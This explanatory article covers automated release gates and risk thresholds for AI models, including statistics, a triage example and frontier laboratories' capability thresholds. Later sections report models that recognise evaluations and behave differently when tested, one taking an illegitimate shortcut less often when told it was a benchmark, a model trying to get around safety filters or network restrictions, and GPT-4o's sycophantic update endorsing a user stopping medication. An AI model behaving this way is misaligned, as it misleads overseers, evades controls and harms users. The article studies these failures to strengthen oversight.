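# Automated risk thresholds in AI release decisions: what they miss and how human review is meant to catch it

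## What an automated release gate checks

A release gate is a decision point that an AI model, or an update to one, must pass before it goes to users. In most software companies, it is one step in a pipeline, the chain of programs that builds, tests and installs each new version. An automated gate compares test results with automated thresholds, which are fixed limits on measured quantities that pass or block a release without a human decision. The release moves on only if every result is within its limit. Otherwise, it stops until someone fixes it or waives the block. Waiving a block is called an override, and so is holding back a release that the gate has passed.

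The provider, such as a company that sells transcription software, develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a court that transcribes its hearings with that software, uses the system in its own work. The provider usually runs the gate, but the deployer controls most of the operational context, meaning the people, task, tools, permissions, scale and human checking that surround the system in use. Contextual risks depend on that context, on the law or on what attackers know, so they can arise without any change to the model's code. To catch them, organisations appoint an assessor, who starts with the gate's results and judges whether the measurements and the context together make a release acceptable. They also run horizon scans, which are regular, organised searches for early signs of change that could create or alter a risk, and name in advance the review triggers,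 or events that reopen a release decision.

### Why organisations automate the check

The most obvious reason to automate a release gate is volume. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, publishes a guide to one such gate, which runs after a new model is tested and before it reaches a staging environment (a test copy of the live system). The guide describes a design but contains no evidence that such gates prevent harm. In the manual process, an assessor looks up the documented limits, compares each new result with them and fills in a form. Standard Intelligence considers this workable for systems that change quarterly or less often, but unsustainable for systems that are continuously retrained. A compliance vendor has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute, because a model retrained every night needs 365 such forms a year.

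An automated gate also gives the same result for the same numbers, whoever is on shift, and it leaves a record. In Standard Intelligence's design, the record contains the calculated change in risk, the residual risk (what remains after safeguards are applied), any flag for legal review, and the decision. An auditor can later use it to reconstruct why a version was released or held back.

Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out. When a launch date is close and a competitor is even closer to launching, a result slightly over an informal limit begins to look tolerable. A limit written down months earlier keeps the company from adjusting it to fit the result, but the incentive remains. The paper concedes that fixing the limit shifts the pressure to the risk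 estimate, because the company can look for a lower estimate instead of raising the limit. In an automated gate, the same pressure would fall on the choice of tests.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk an organisation will accept. Older industries state theirs as numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Frameworks with two such limits typically require operators to reduce risks that fall between them as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI equivalent might cap the percentage-point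 increase in the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

Risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, engineers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. So the frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Testing whether a model can write a working attack program is far more reliable than estimating how many attacks will follow. But ability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well their targets have prepared.

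Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it accepts. It then draws up risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates only to inform the decision. Regulators also use a cruder filter, the amount of computation that went into training. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that figure for picking out models for closer scrutiny, but not for deciding whether a release is acceptable.

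An ordinary product gate sets limits on properties of the model's output, such as accuracy within a subgroup. These are neither risk thresholds nor capability thresholds in this sense, and they relate to harm only because someone had judged that a larger change would be worrying. Whatever the limit applies to, a careful organisation keeps a safety margin between it and the measured result, to allow for measurement error and for change after the measurement.

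### The four signals of a product gate

In Standard Intelligence's design, the gate runs on any change to the model, its training data, its input features or the logic that processes its output. Changes to logging or infrastructure skip the gate unless they alter the system's risk profile. The gate uses four kinds of automated signal to compare the current version's stored profile with the candidate's projected profile.

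Subgroup performance comes first because average accuracy can hold steady while results for a minority get worse. If a subgroup makes up 5% of cases and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point. A gain of slightly more than half a point in the remaining cases would offset this, so the evaluation has to report results for each group separately.

The ratio of selection rates compares how often a system picks people from two groups, whether for a loan, an interview or urgent care. Each group's selection rate is the share of its members that the system picks, and dividing one rate by the other gives 1 when they are equal. Standard Intelligence describes 0.02 as the typical tolerance for a change in this ratio but gives no derivation for the figure. If a gate compared each update only with its predecessor and set no minimum ratio, five updates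 that each lowered the ratio by 0.014 would all pass, even though together they would take it from 0.833 to 0.763.

A shift in the score distribution can matter even when accuracy does not change. Many systems score each case and act on those above a cut-off. If the scores rise and the cut-off stays the same, the system acts on more cases.

Feature importance measures how much the model's output depends on each input. A common way to estimate it is to shuffle one input's values among the cases and see how far accuracy falls. Standard Intelligence's design calls for review when feature importance changes materially, even if the outputs are stable, because the model has begun to rely on different evidence. The concern is greatest with proxies, such as a postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity or income in a model that has neither among its inputs.

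The guide uses the population stability index, a statistic from banking, to check score distributions. Statisticians have examined the index's customary limits in some detail and found them flawed.

### The population stability index and its cut-offs

Sort the scores into bins. For each bin, let e be the expected share of cases (in a release gate, the share under the current version) and a the actual share (under the candidate). The index is the sum over all bins of

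(a − e) × ln(a / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a bin has grown, both factors are positive; if it has shrunk, both are negative. Every term is therefore zero or more, and a shift in one bin cannot cancel a shift in another. Two identical distributions give an index of 0.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. Lewis read a value below 0.10 as no change worth acting on, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and a value above 0.25 as a material change that might require a new model. Those thresholds came from an example. Yurdakul (2018) observed in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that practitioners apply them without considering how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

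The cut-offs also ignore the number of cases and the number of bins, although both affect how far the index moves by chance. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, as do Potgieter and colleagues. In the standard formula, the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one distribution but not the other. A gate with a rarely used top bin could therefore block a release because a single case was missing from that bin.

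Potgieter and colleagues measured the problem by simulating a million data sets for each of several combinations of sample size and bin count. With 50 people, ten equally likely bins and no shift in the population, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of the data sets, so about one bank in four would have started to rebuild a sound model. With 500 people and a true shift of 0.10 on the index's own scale, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of the data sets, which Potgieter and colleagues count as a failure to detect the shift. The false alarms in small samples are the stronger finding, because a true value of 0.10 is at the bottom of the range that Lewis marked for investigation, well short of reconstruction. A large sample that stays under 0.25 therefore gives roughly the answer he intended.

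Replacing the cut-offs with an ordinary significance test creates the opposite problem. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though no lender would care about the difference. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the organisation first state the largest shift it can tolerate, say five percentage points in any one bin, and then calculate the limit from that figure, the sample size and the number of bins. This approach is better, and it also requires someone to decide what size of shift matters, which people can avoid doing when they use the customary cut-offs.

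Using the index at a release gate is also odd because the model changes while the cases can stay the same, whereas in a bank the model stays fixed and the customers change. Any experience behind the 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds comes from the bank's problem.

### A triage assistant goes through the gate

In an invented example, a provider sells hospitals a triage assistant that reads a new patient's notes and vital signs, gives a score, and flags patients who may need urgent care. One hospital group uses it for 200,000 cases a year. A nurse sees every patient and treats the flag as a second opinion. The provider has retrained the model and tests the candidate version on 3,000 recorded cases, 1,500 from each of two patient groups. The reference figures for the current version come from its past year of use. A severe failure occurs when the assistant gives a patient who is in immediate danger a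 score in the lowest band.

| Check | Current version | Candidate | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patients found, weakest age group | 92% | 91% | Fall of 2 points | Pass |
| Ratio of flag rates, group A to group B | 0.833 | 0.819 | Change of 0.02 | Pass |
| Score shares: low, middle, high | 50 / 30 / 20% | 45 / 30 / 25% | Index of 0.10 | Pass (0.016) |
| Share of total importance: postcode | 3% | 4% | Rise of 2 points | Pass |
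| Severe failures in testing | not compared | 0 in 3,000 | 0 | Pass |

The candidate passes every check. The current version flags 15% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.833. The candidate flags 258 of the 1,500 test patients in group A (17.2%) and 315 of the 1,500 in group B (21.0%), a ratio of 0.819. The ratio changes by 0.014, which is within the tolerance of 0.02.

If the candidate had flagged just two fewer patients in group A, 256 instead of 258, the ratio would have been 0.813, the change just over 0.02, and the gate would have blocked the release. With groups of this size, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's ratio of roughly 0.71 to 0.95, so the test cannot distinguish a change of 0.014 from one several times larger in either direction. The provider could measure the change more precisely by running both versions on the same patients,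 which cancels part of the error, or by testing many more patients. Even an exact ratio would not show whether the two groups need urgent care equally often, and so whether 1 is the right target.

The low band contributes (0.45 − 0.50) × ln(0.45/0.50), or 0.0053, to the stability index. The middle band is unchanged and contributes nothing. The high band contributes (0.25 − 0.20) × ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.0112. The sum is about 0.016, far below 0.10, which counts as no substantial change on the customary scale. Yet the shift is almost certainly real. Potgieter and colleagues note that when nothing has changed, the sample size multiplied by the index follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. Here that product is 49, and it would exceed 6 by chance only one time in twenty. Over a year, the move from 20% to 25% puts 10,000 more patients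 in the high band.

### What zero failures in 3,000 cases can support

The most reassuring line in the table is the last one, and it supports less than most readers would guess. Suppose the true rate of severe failure is p, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance of getting through one case without a failure is 1 − p, and through n cases it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

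(1 − p)^n = 0.05

We can solve for p by taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, a test of 3,000 cases with no severe failures therefore can't rule out a rate of one severe failure per 1,000 patients, which would mean 200 a year for a hospital group with 200,000 cases a year.

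The figure of 200 severe failures a year is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But a model with a true rate of 0.05% would cause about 100 severe failures a year and still have about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without one. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the provider would need 600,000 cases with no failures. The limit is much higher for small subgroups, since no failures among 150 patients is compatible with a rate of 2%.

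All of this assumes that the test cases are drawn at random from the patients the assistant will serve. If the provider took them all from one hospital, or had already used them to tune the model, the 0.1% ceiling does not hold for other patients.

The same arithmetic shows why counting failures cannot confirm the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours. That would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

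*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-tier release gate for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions through software tools. The developer first replays known incidents and tolerates no repeat in the highest-priority scenarios. The developer then stress-tests the agent in a simulated or sealed-off environment, with caps on the rates of successful attacks and catastrophic events. The paper gives 0.1% as an example cap for catastrophic events. Finally, the agent runs on limited live traffic, with automatic rollback if it breaks a rule. By the rule of three, a tester needs at least 3,000 independent runs without a catastrophic event to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A gate that compares only the observed rate with the cap would pass an agent after ten such runs, since zero is below 0.1%. Qi and colleagues recommend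 reporting 95% confidence intervals, and the cap makes sense only if the gate applies it to the upper end of the interval.

### The frontier counterpart

Frontier laboratories also compare test results with limits, but they state most of those limits in words rather than numbers. They run two kinds of tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Safeguard tests measure whether protections work, including the model's refusals, the filters on its output and the isolation of the environment it runs in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of both models and safeguards at each stage, from research to internal use to public release, with a safety review before a model advances. In one safeguard test, teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of their sealed environment and reach the live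 internet.

The limits are levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. More specific definitions follow for each field. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions that companies had published for cyberattacks and found that they relied heavily on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without saying how much that is. Many of the definitions don't specify the baseline for comparison, or whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. As a result, two competent teams could apply the same definition to the same test results and disagree.

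Jackson and colleagues found a few numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks for an expert. Meta referred to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. A script could not read any of these quantities off a test log. To apply Magic's threshold, for example, someone must first estimate what an attack costs with and without the model.

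The laboratory automates much of the measurement and leaves the verdict to people, as OpenAI did with Astra, a model with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level after several days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments. OpenAI then ran more tests and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. For more than three weeks, the company had test results and a written limit but no firm answer as to whether the results exceeded the limit. A product gate returns pass or block almost instantly, but "cannot rule out" describes this kind of evidence more accurately, and OpenAI acted on that finding by pausing some of the work on the model.

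What happens when a model crosses a threshold also depends on wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and at the Critical level it applies the same condition during development. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes an assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added a new set of tracked capability levels to its framework.

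A company can also change its written limits. On 18 August, between the two Astra announcements, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was redrafting the framework. Much of the document dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the company presented the revision as part of a wider tightening. Fixing a limit in advance is meant to stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. That protection weakens when the company can redraft the limit with a model already close to it, even though a framework from 2023 probably did need updating and the revision may be part of a tightening, as the company says.

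## Why a release can pass every threshold and still be unsafe

The triage assistant passed all five checks, but whether those results show it is safe for patients depends on facts the provider did not test. A test result holds only under assumptions about who uses the system and for what, who might attack it, and which rules apply. An automated gate tests different models while keeping everything else fixed, including these assumptions.

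Suppose the assistant's true rate of severe failure is 0.05%, or 100 failures a year. If a nurse sees every patient and notices 95 of these failures, five go unnoticed. If the hospital later sends low-scoring patients to the waiting room without seeing a nurse, all 100 go unnoticed. The number of unnoticed failures is the number of cases multiplied by the failure rate and by the share of failures that nobody catches. The gate measures only the failure rate, so its results would stay the same even though unnoticed failures had risen twentyfold.

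A pass can mislead for four reasons: nobody listed the risk, the measure does not track the harm, the assumptions have changed since the test, or the test no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. Fixing one of these problems often does nothing to fix the others.

### Nobody listed the risk

Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that a plant's risk model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its analysts may have skipped accidents during shutdown because they thought these added negligible risk. Other omissions are failures that nobody has recognised as possible.

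Engineers can handle a known omission with a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst case and checks whether it would matter. Suppose the triage provider knows that its 3,000 test cases included no patients with notes in Spanish. If such patients make up 1% of the hospital group's cases, or 2,000 a year, and 2% of them are in immediate danger, the assistant can miss at most 40 of these emergencies a year. The provider can then decide whether 40 is tolerable or whether it needs Spanish test cases first.

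No such calculation is possible for a risk nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. In a reactor, a margin can be physical, such as a stronger containment building that holds back radioactive material whatever caused the accident. In a release gate, the margin is usually only the distance between one measured quantity and its threshold. A wider margin on the ratio of flag rates doesn't protect a patient whose score is too low because the assistant treated last year's blood pressure as today's. The nurse is closer to a containment building, since she can catch a bad score whatever produced it.

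Longer lists of risks help up to a point. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) relay a warning that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. They add that incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones. Many frontier companies' frameworks also focus on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover the setting in which people use them less systematically.

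### The measure does not track the harm

A provider can list the right risk but test for it with the wrong measure. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, so the test understates what the model can do.

An automated test can overstate what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports that Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign without help and deliver 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a related, nearly identical molecule. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. One run delivered 17 unranked designs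 after dropping the requirement to avoid the related molecule, and the other delivered nothing.

The two models performed almost equally well on the short tests but very differently on a task closer to a real project. Anthropic used this difference in concluding that Opus 5 stays below its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Three runs are weak evidence, which the company partly acknowledges by saying that it has not done these experiments at scale, and they supported the conclusion that was more convenient for a release. But an assessor can probably learn more about Opus 5 as a research assistant from these runs than from more precise scores on the short tests.

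Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in another test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening systems. It is not confident that a difference between models on this test would carry over to real attempts to evade screening.

### The assumptions change after the test

A correct test result can be wrong six months later, even if the model hasn't changed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with an invented company that, after a long period of safe use and requests from customers, raises the number of prompts they may send each hour. Some customers have been running the model in a loop, as an agent that chooses its own next step. The old limit stopped these agents several minutes into each hour. Now they can run without a break, start-ups sell them to the public, and journalists discover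 that a political group has used them to destabilise a small country's government.

A higher usage limit looks like one of the infrastructure changes that skip Standard Intelligence's gate, so the gate would have caught this only if someone had realised that the new limit changed the risk. Rerunning the old tests would not have helped, because the model would have given much the same answers.

O'Brien and colleagues list other ways risk can grow after release. Researchers may find new techniques that make an existing model more capable, such as connecting it to external tools. Some harms arise only when the system interacts with other systems or organisations, and others take time to develop. A deployer can change the task, a legislature can change the law, and an attacker can find a new weakness. Each of these changes needs a different kind of review.

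### The test no longer separates models

A test saturates when all the relevant models score at or near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, scored about 100% on the hacking exercises in Cybench, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card. The critique quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the company "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

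The scoring rule probably contributed. Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each exercise and needed to succeed only once. If a model succeeds on a share q of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^30

A model that succeeds one time in five scores 99.9% on this measure, and a model that succeeds every time scores 100%. The scores are nearly the same, even though the difference between the models would matter a great deal to an attacker.

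A limit can also go stale before the test does. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches 0.221, the average for human experts. Four recent models scored as follows:

| Model | Score | Multiple of expert average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 2.7 |

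The four scores still differ, but a gate with a limit of 0.221 would give the same result for all of them. For an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic added two measures that better distinguish recent models. It set no limits for them and uses them only for qualitative insight, so a person has to interpret them.

When every model reaches the ceiling of a capability test, the test is saturated. It can no longer show that any of the models is safe, and the company has to look for other evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have triggered its second biology threshold. On a saturated safeguard test, by contrast, every model passes. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of an earlier system card, describes a test of harmful requests as saturated at 99.78%. Such a test can still reveal that a new version is much worse than the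 old one, but it is of little use for choosing between two good ones.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to the Opus 4.6 card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not put this into words. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

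Anthropic tries to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. During behavioural audits, its investigators use tools that read the model's internal states, and they use another model to judge whether this awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. The post reasonably objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

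Two studies from November 2026 offer limited evidence, and they point in opposite directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting, illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task included an extra line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. A gate with a 10% limit would have passed Fable 5.2 only with the added line.

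Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the reverse in a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The model's interpretation of what was being tested seems to have mattered most. When it correctly inferred in its reasoning that the test concerned warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it inferred that the test concerned resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests only approximately match the real cases and that six models is a small sample.

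If a model's awareness of being tested can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is, a company would not know which way to adjust the result. A larger safety margin could allow for the error only if awareness always made the model look safer. According to Infobae, OpenAI also says that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so a provider cannot fix the problem permanently.

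### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) explains in detail how the update passed OpenAI's release process.

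OpenAI used four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations scored the model on datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

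The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". No launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers were uneasy, and it chose to launch.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. By then, users had reported alarming conversations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and another in which it insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

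Part of the cause was a change in training, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on these ratings, so if flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test. OpenAI does not draw this connection, but it says that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

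Three of the four failures contributed. Sycophancy was a known omission, because OpenAI had discussed the risk and discouraged the behaviour in its written guidelines but left it out of the launch tests. Users' approval was a poor measure of their welfare. Use had also shifted, and OpenAI was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, and to act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

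OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the release, but they had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls it the biggest miss that OpenAI let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That comes close to saying the humans were right and the metrics were wrong, which goes further than the evidence. The testers' unease was a good reason to delay the launch and look harder, but we don't know whether a second look would have found the problem.

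One case also can't show how often testers' warnings are correct. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they find something slightly off in most updates, the remark is weak evidence of a problem, and a company that blocked every such update would release very few. Public cases are a biased sample, because a company that holds back a good update on a false warning has no reason to publish a post-mortem.

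### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against relying on model tests in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email lures someone to a malicious page. The email may be ordinary, such as a deadline reminder with a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Because an attacker can always withhold the incriminating context, a stricter model refuses more honest users without stopping the attacker. To produce disinformation, a propagandist can likewise ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading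 frame afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

This argument mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and other failures. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, so testing the model can show whether it is safe in that respect. They also say that testing and training models for safety is worthwhile. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less about what to test than their papers' titles suggest.

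Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is now out of date. They played down how much models could help bioterrorists, because the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Two years later, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It calls this a conservative assumption because it cannot say with full confidence whether the model meets the definition. In internal monitoring, Anthropic also found Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. This behavior came from the model itself, with no malicious user hiding the context. Yet several of Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse sit outside the model, roughly where Narayanan and Kapoor would put them. These protections include filters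 that run alongside the model and controls on who may bypass those filters.

A release gate provides stronger evidence when it blocks a model than when it passes one. A model that produces intrinsically harmful material is unsafe in almost any setting, so one bad result can justify stopping its release, but a good result applies only to the settings that the test represents.

### Adding another metric

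When a risk is known, recurs and can be measured, the right way to close one of these gaps is to add the missing test, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. Most product gates would be better with more such tests. Some can be added before anything goes wrong. Frontier laboratories test for help with biological weapons without waiting for an attack, because someone reasoned that one could happen. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy before April 2025, since Anthropic had studied it in 2023, as Georgetown Law mentions.

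But a new metric can only cover a risk that somebody has already thought of. Even then it may come late, as when OpenAI had discussed sycophancy but added a test for it only after the failure. A new metric also doesn't address a change in assumptions if it measures the same model in the same imagined setting. The company that raised its usage limit needed to watch how customers used the model, which another score on the model would not have shown. A harder test does fix saturation, but only until the next generation of models reaches that test's ceiling.

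Every added metric also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a provider runs 50 independent checks, and each has a 5% chance of blocking a sound release because of random variation. The chance that at least one will block it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. To reduce that to 5%, the provider would have to loosen each limit until it gave a false alarm only about once in 1,000 releases, and each check would then miss more real problems. If the provider kept the tight limits, it would have to waive blocks on nearly every release, and staff who routinely waive blocks are likely to eventually waive one that flags a real problem.

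Adding a metric only after a failure is more serious when the provider cannot undo that failure. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not reverse the effects of advice people had already taken. O'Brien and colleagues note that their remedies, such as usage limits and shutdown, are largely unenforceable once a developer releases a model for anyone to download. The developer can add the missing test for its next release, but the model that failed stays in circulation.

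## Checking how and where the deployer uses the system

A hospital can start using the triage assistant for a new purpose without changing its code. Because the model is the same, no release gate runs, and the old passing results stay on file. To find out whether those results still apply, an assessor has to compare the context the tests were designed for with how the hospital uses the assistant now.

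### Comparing the assumed context with actual use

The assessor first lists the assumptions behind the tests. Some are in the provider's instructions, but the assessor has to infer others from the test data. For example, if all 3,000 recorded cases came from emergency departments, one assumption is that the system will be used for emergency patients, even if nobody stated it. The list should cover the population, the task, the users' skill, the connected tools and their permissions, the scale of use, and how much a human checks before acting.

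Next to each assumption, the assessor records what the deployer actually does and the evidence for it. A contract requiring a nurse to see every patient is weaker evidence than a week of records showing when a nurse saw each one.

The assessor then judges whether each difference matters. A difference matters if it raises the number of cases, the failure rate or the share of failures that nobody catches, or if it makes each failure more harmful. Sometimes the assessor can settle this with a calculation from existing data. Otherwise, the provider has to test the system in the new setting, or the deployer has to return to the old one.

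Suppose the hospital group connects the assistant to its telephone advice line, which takes 300,000 calls a year. Call handlers with no clinical training type in what callers tell them. A nurse rings back the callers the assistant flags, and everyone else gets a text message with self-care advice.

| | What the tests assumed | Use on the telephone line | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Emergency patients, 10% urgent | Callers, 1% urgent | Test on recorded calls |
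| Task | Second opinion for a nurse | Decides who speaks to a nurse | Each miss does more harm |
| Users' skill | Nurses who take vital signs | Handlers who type in what they hear | Test with real handlers |
| Tools and permissions | Displays a flag | Also sends the text and closes the call | Remove these permissions for now |
| Scale | 200,000 cases a year | 300,000 more | Recalculate expected failures |
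| Human checking | Nurse sees every patient | Nurse speaks only to flagged callers | Not acceptable on present evidence |

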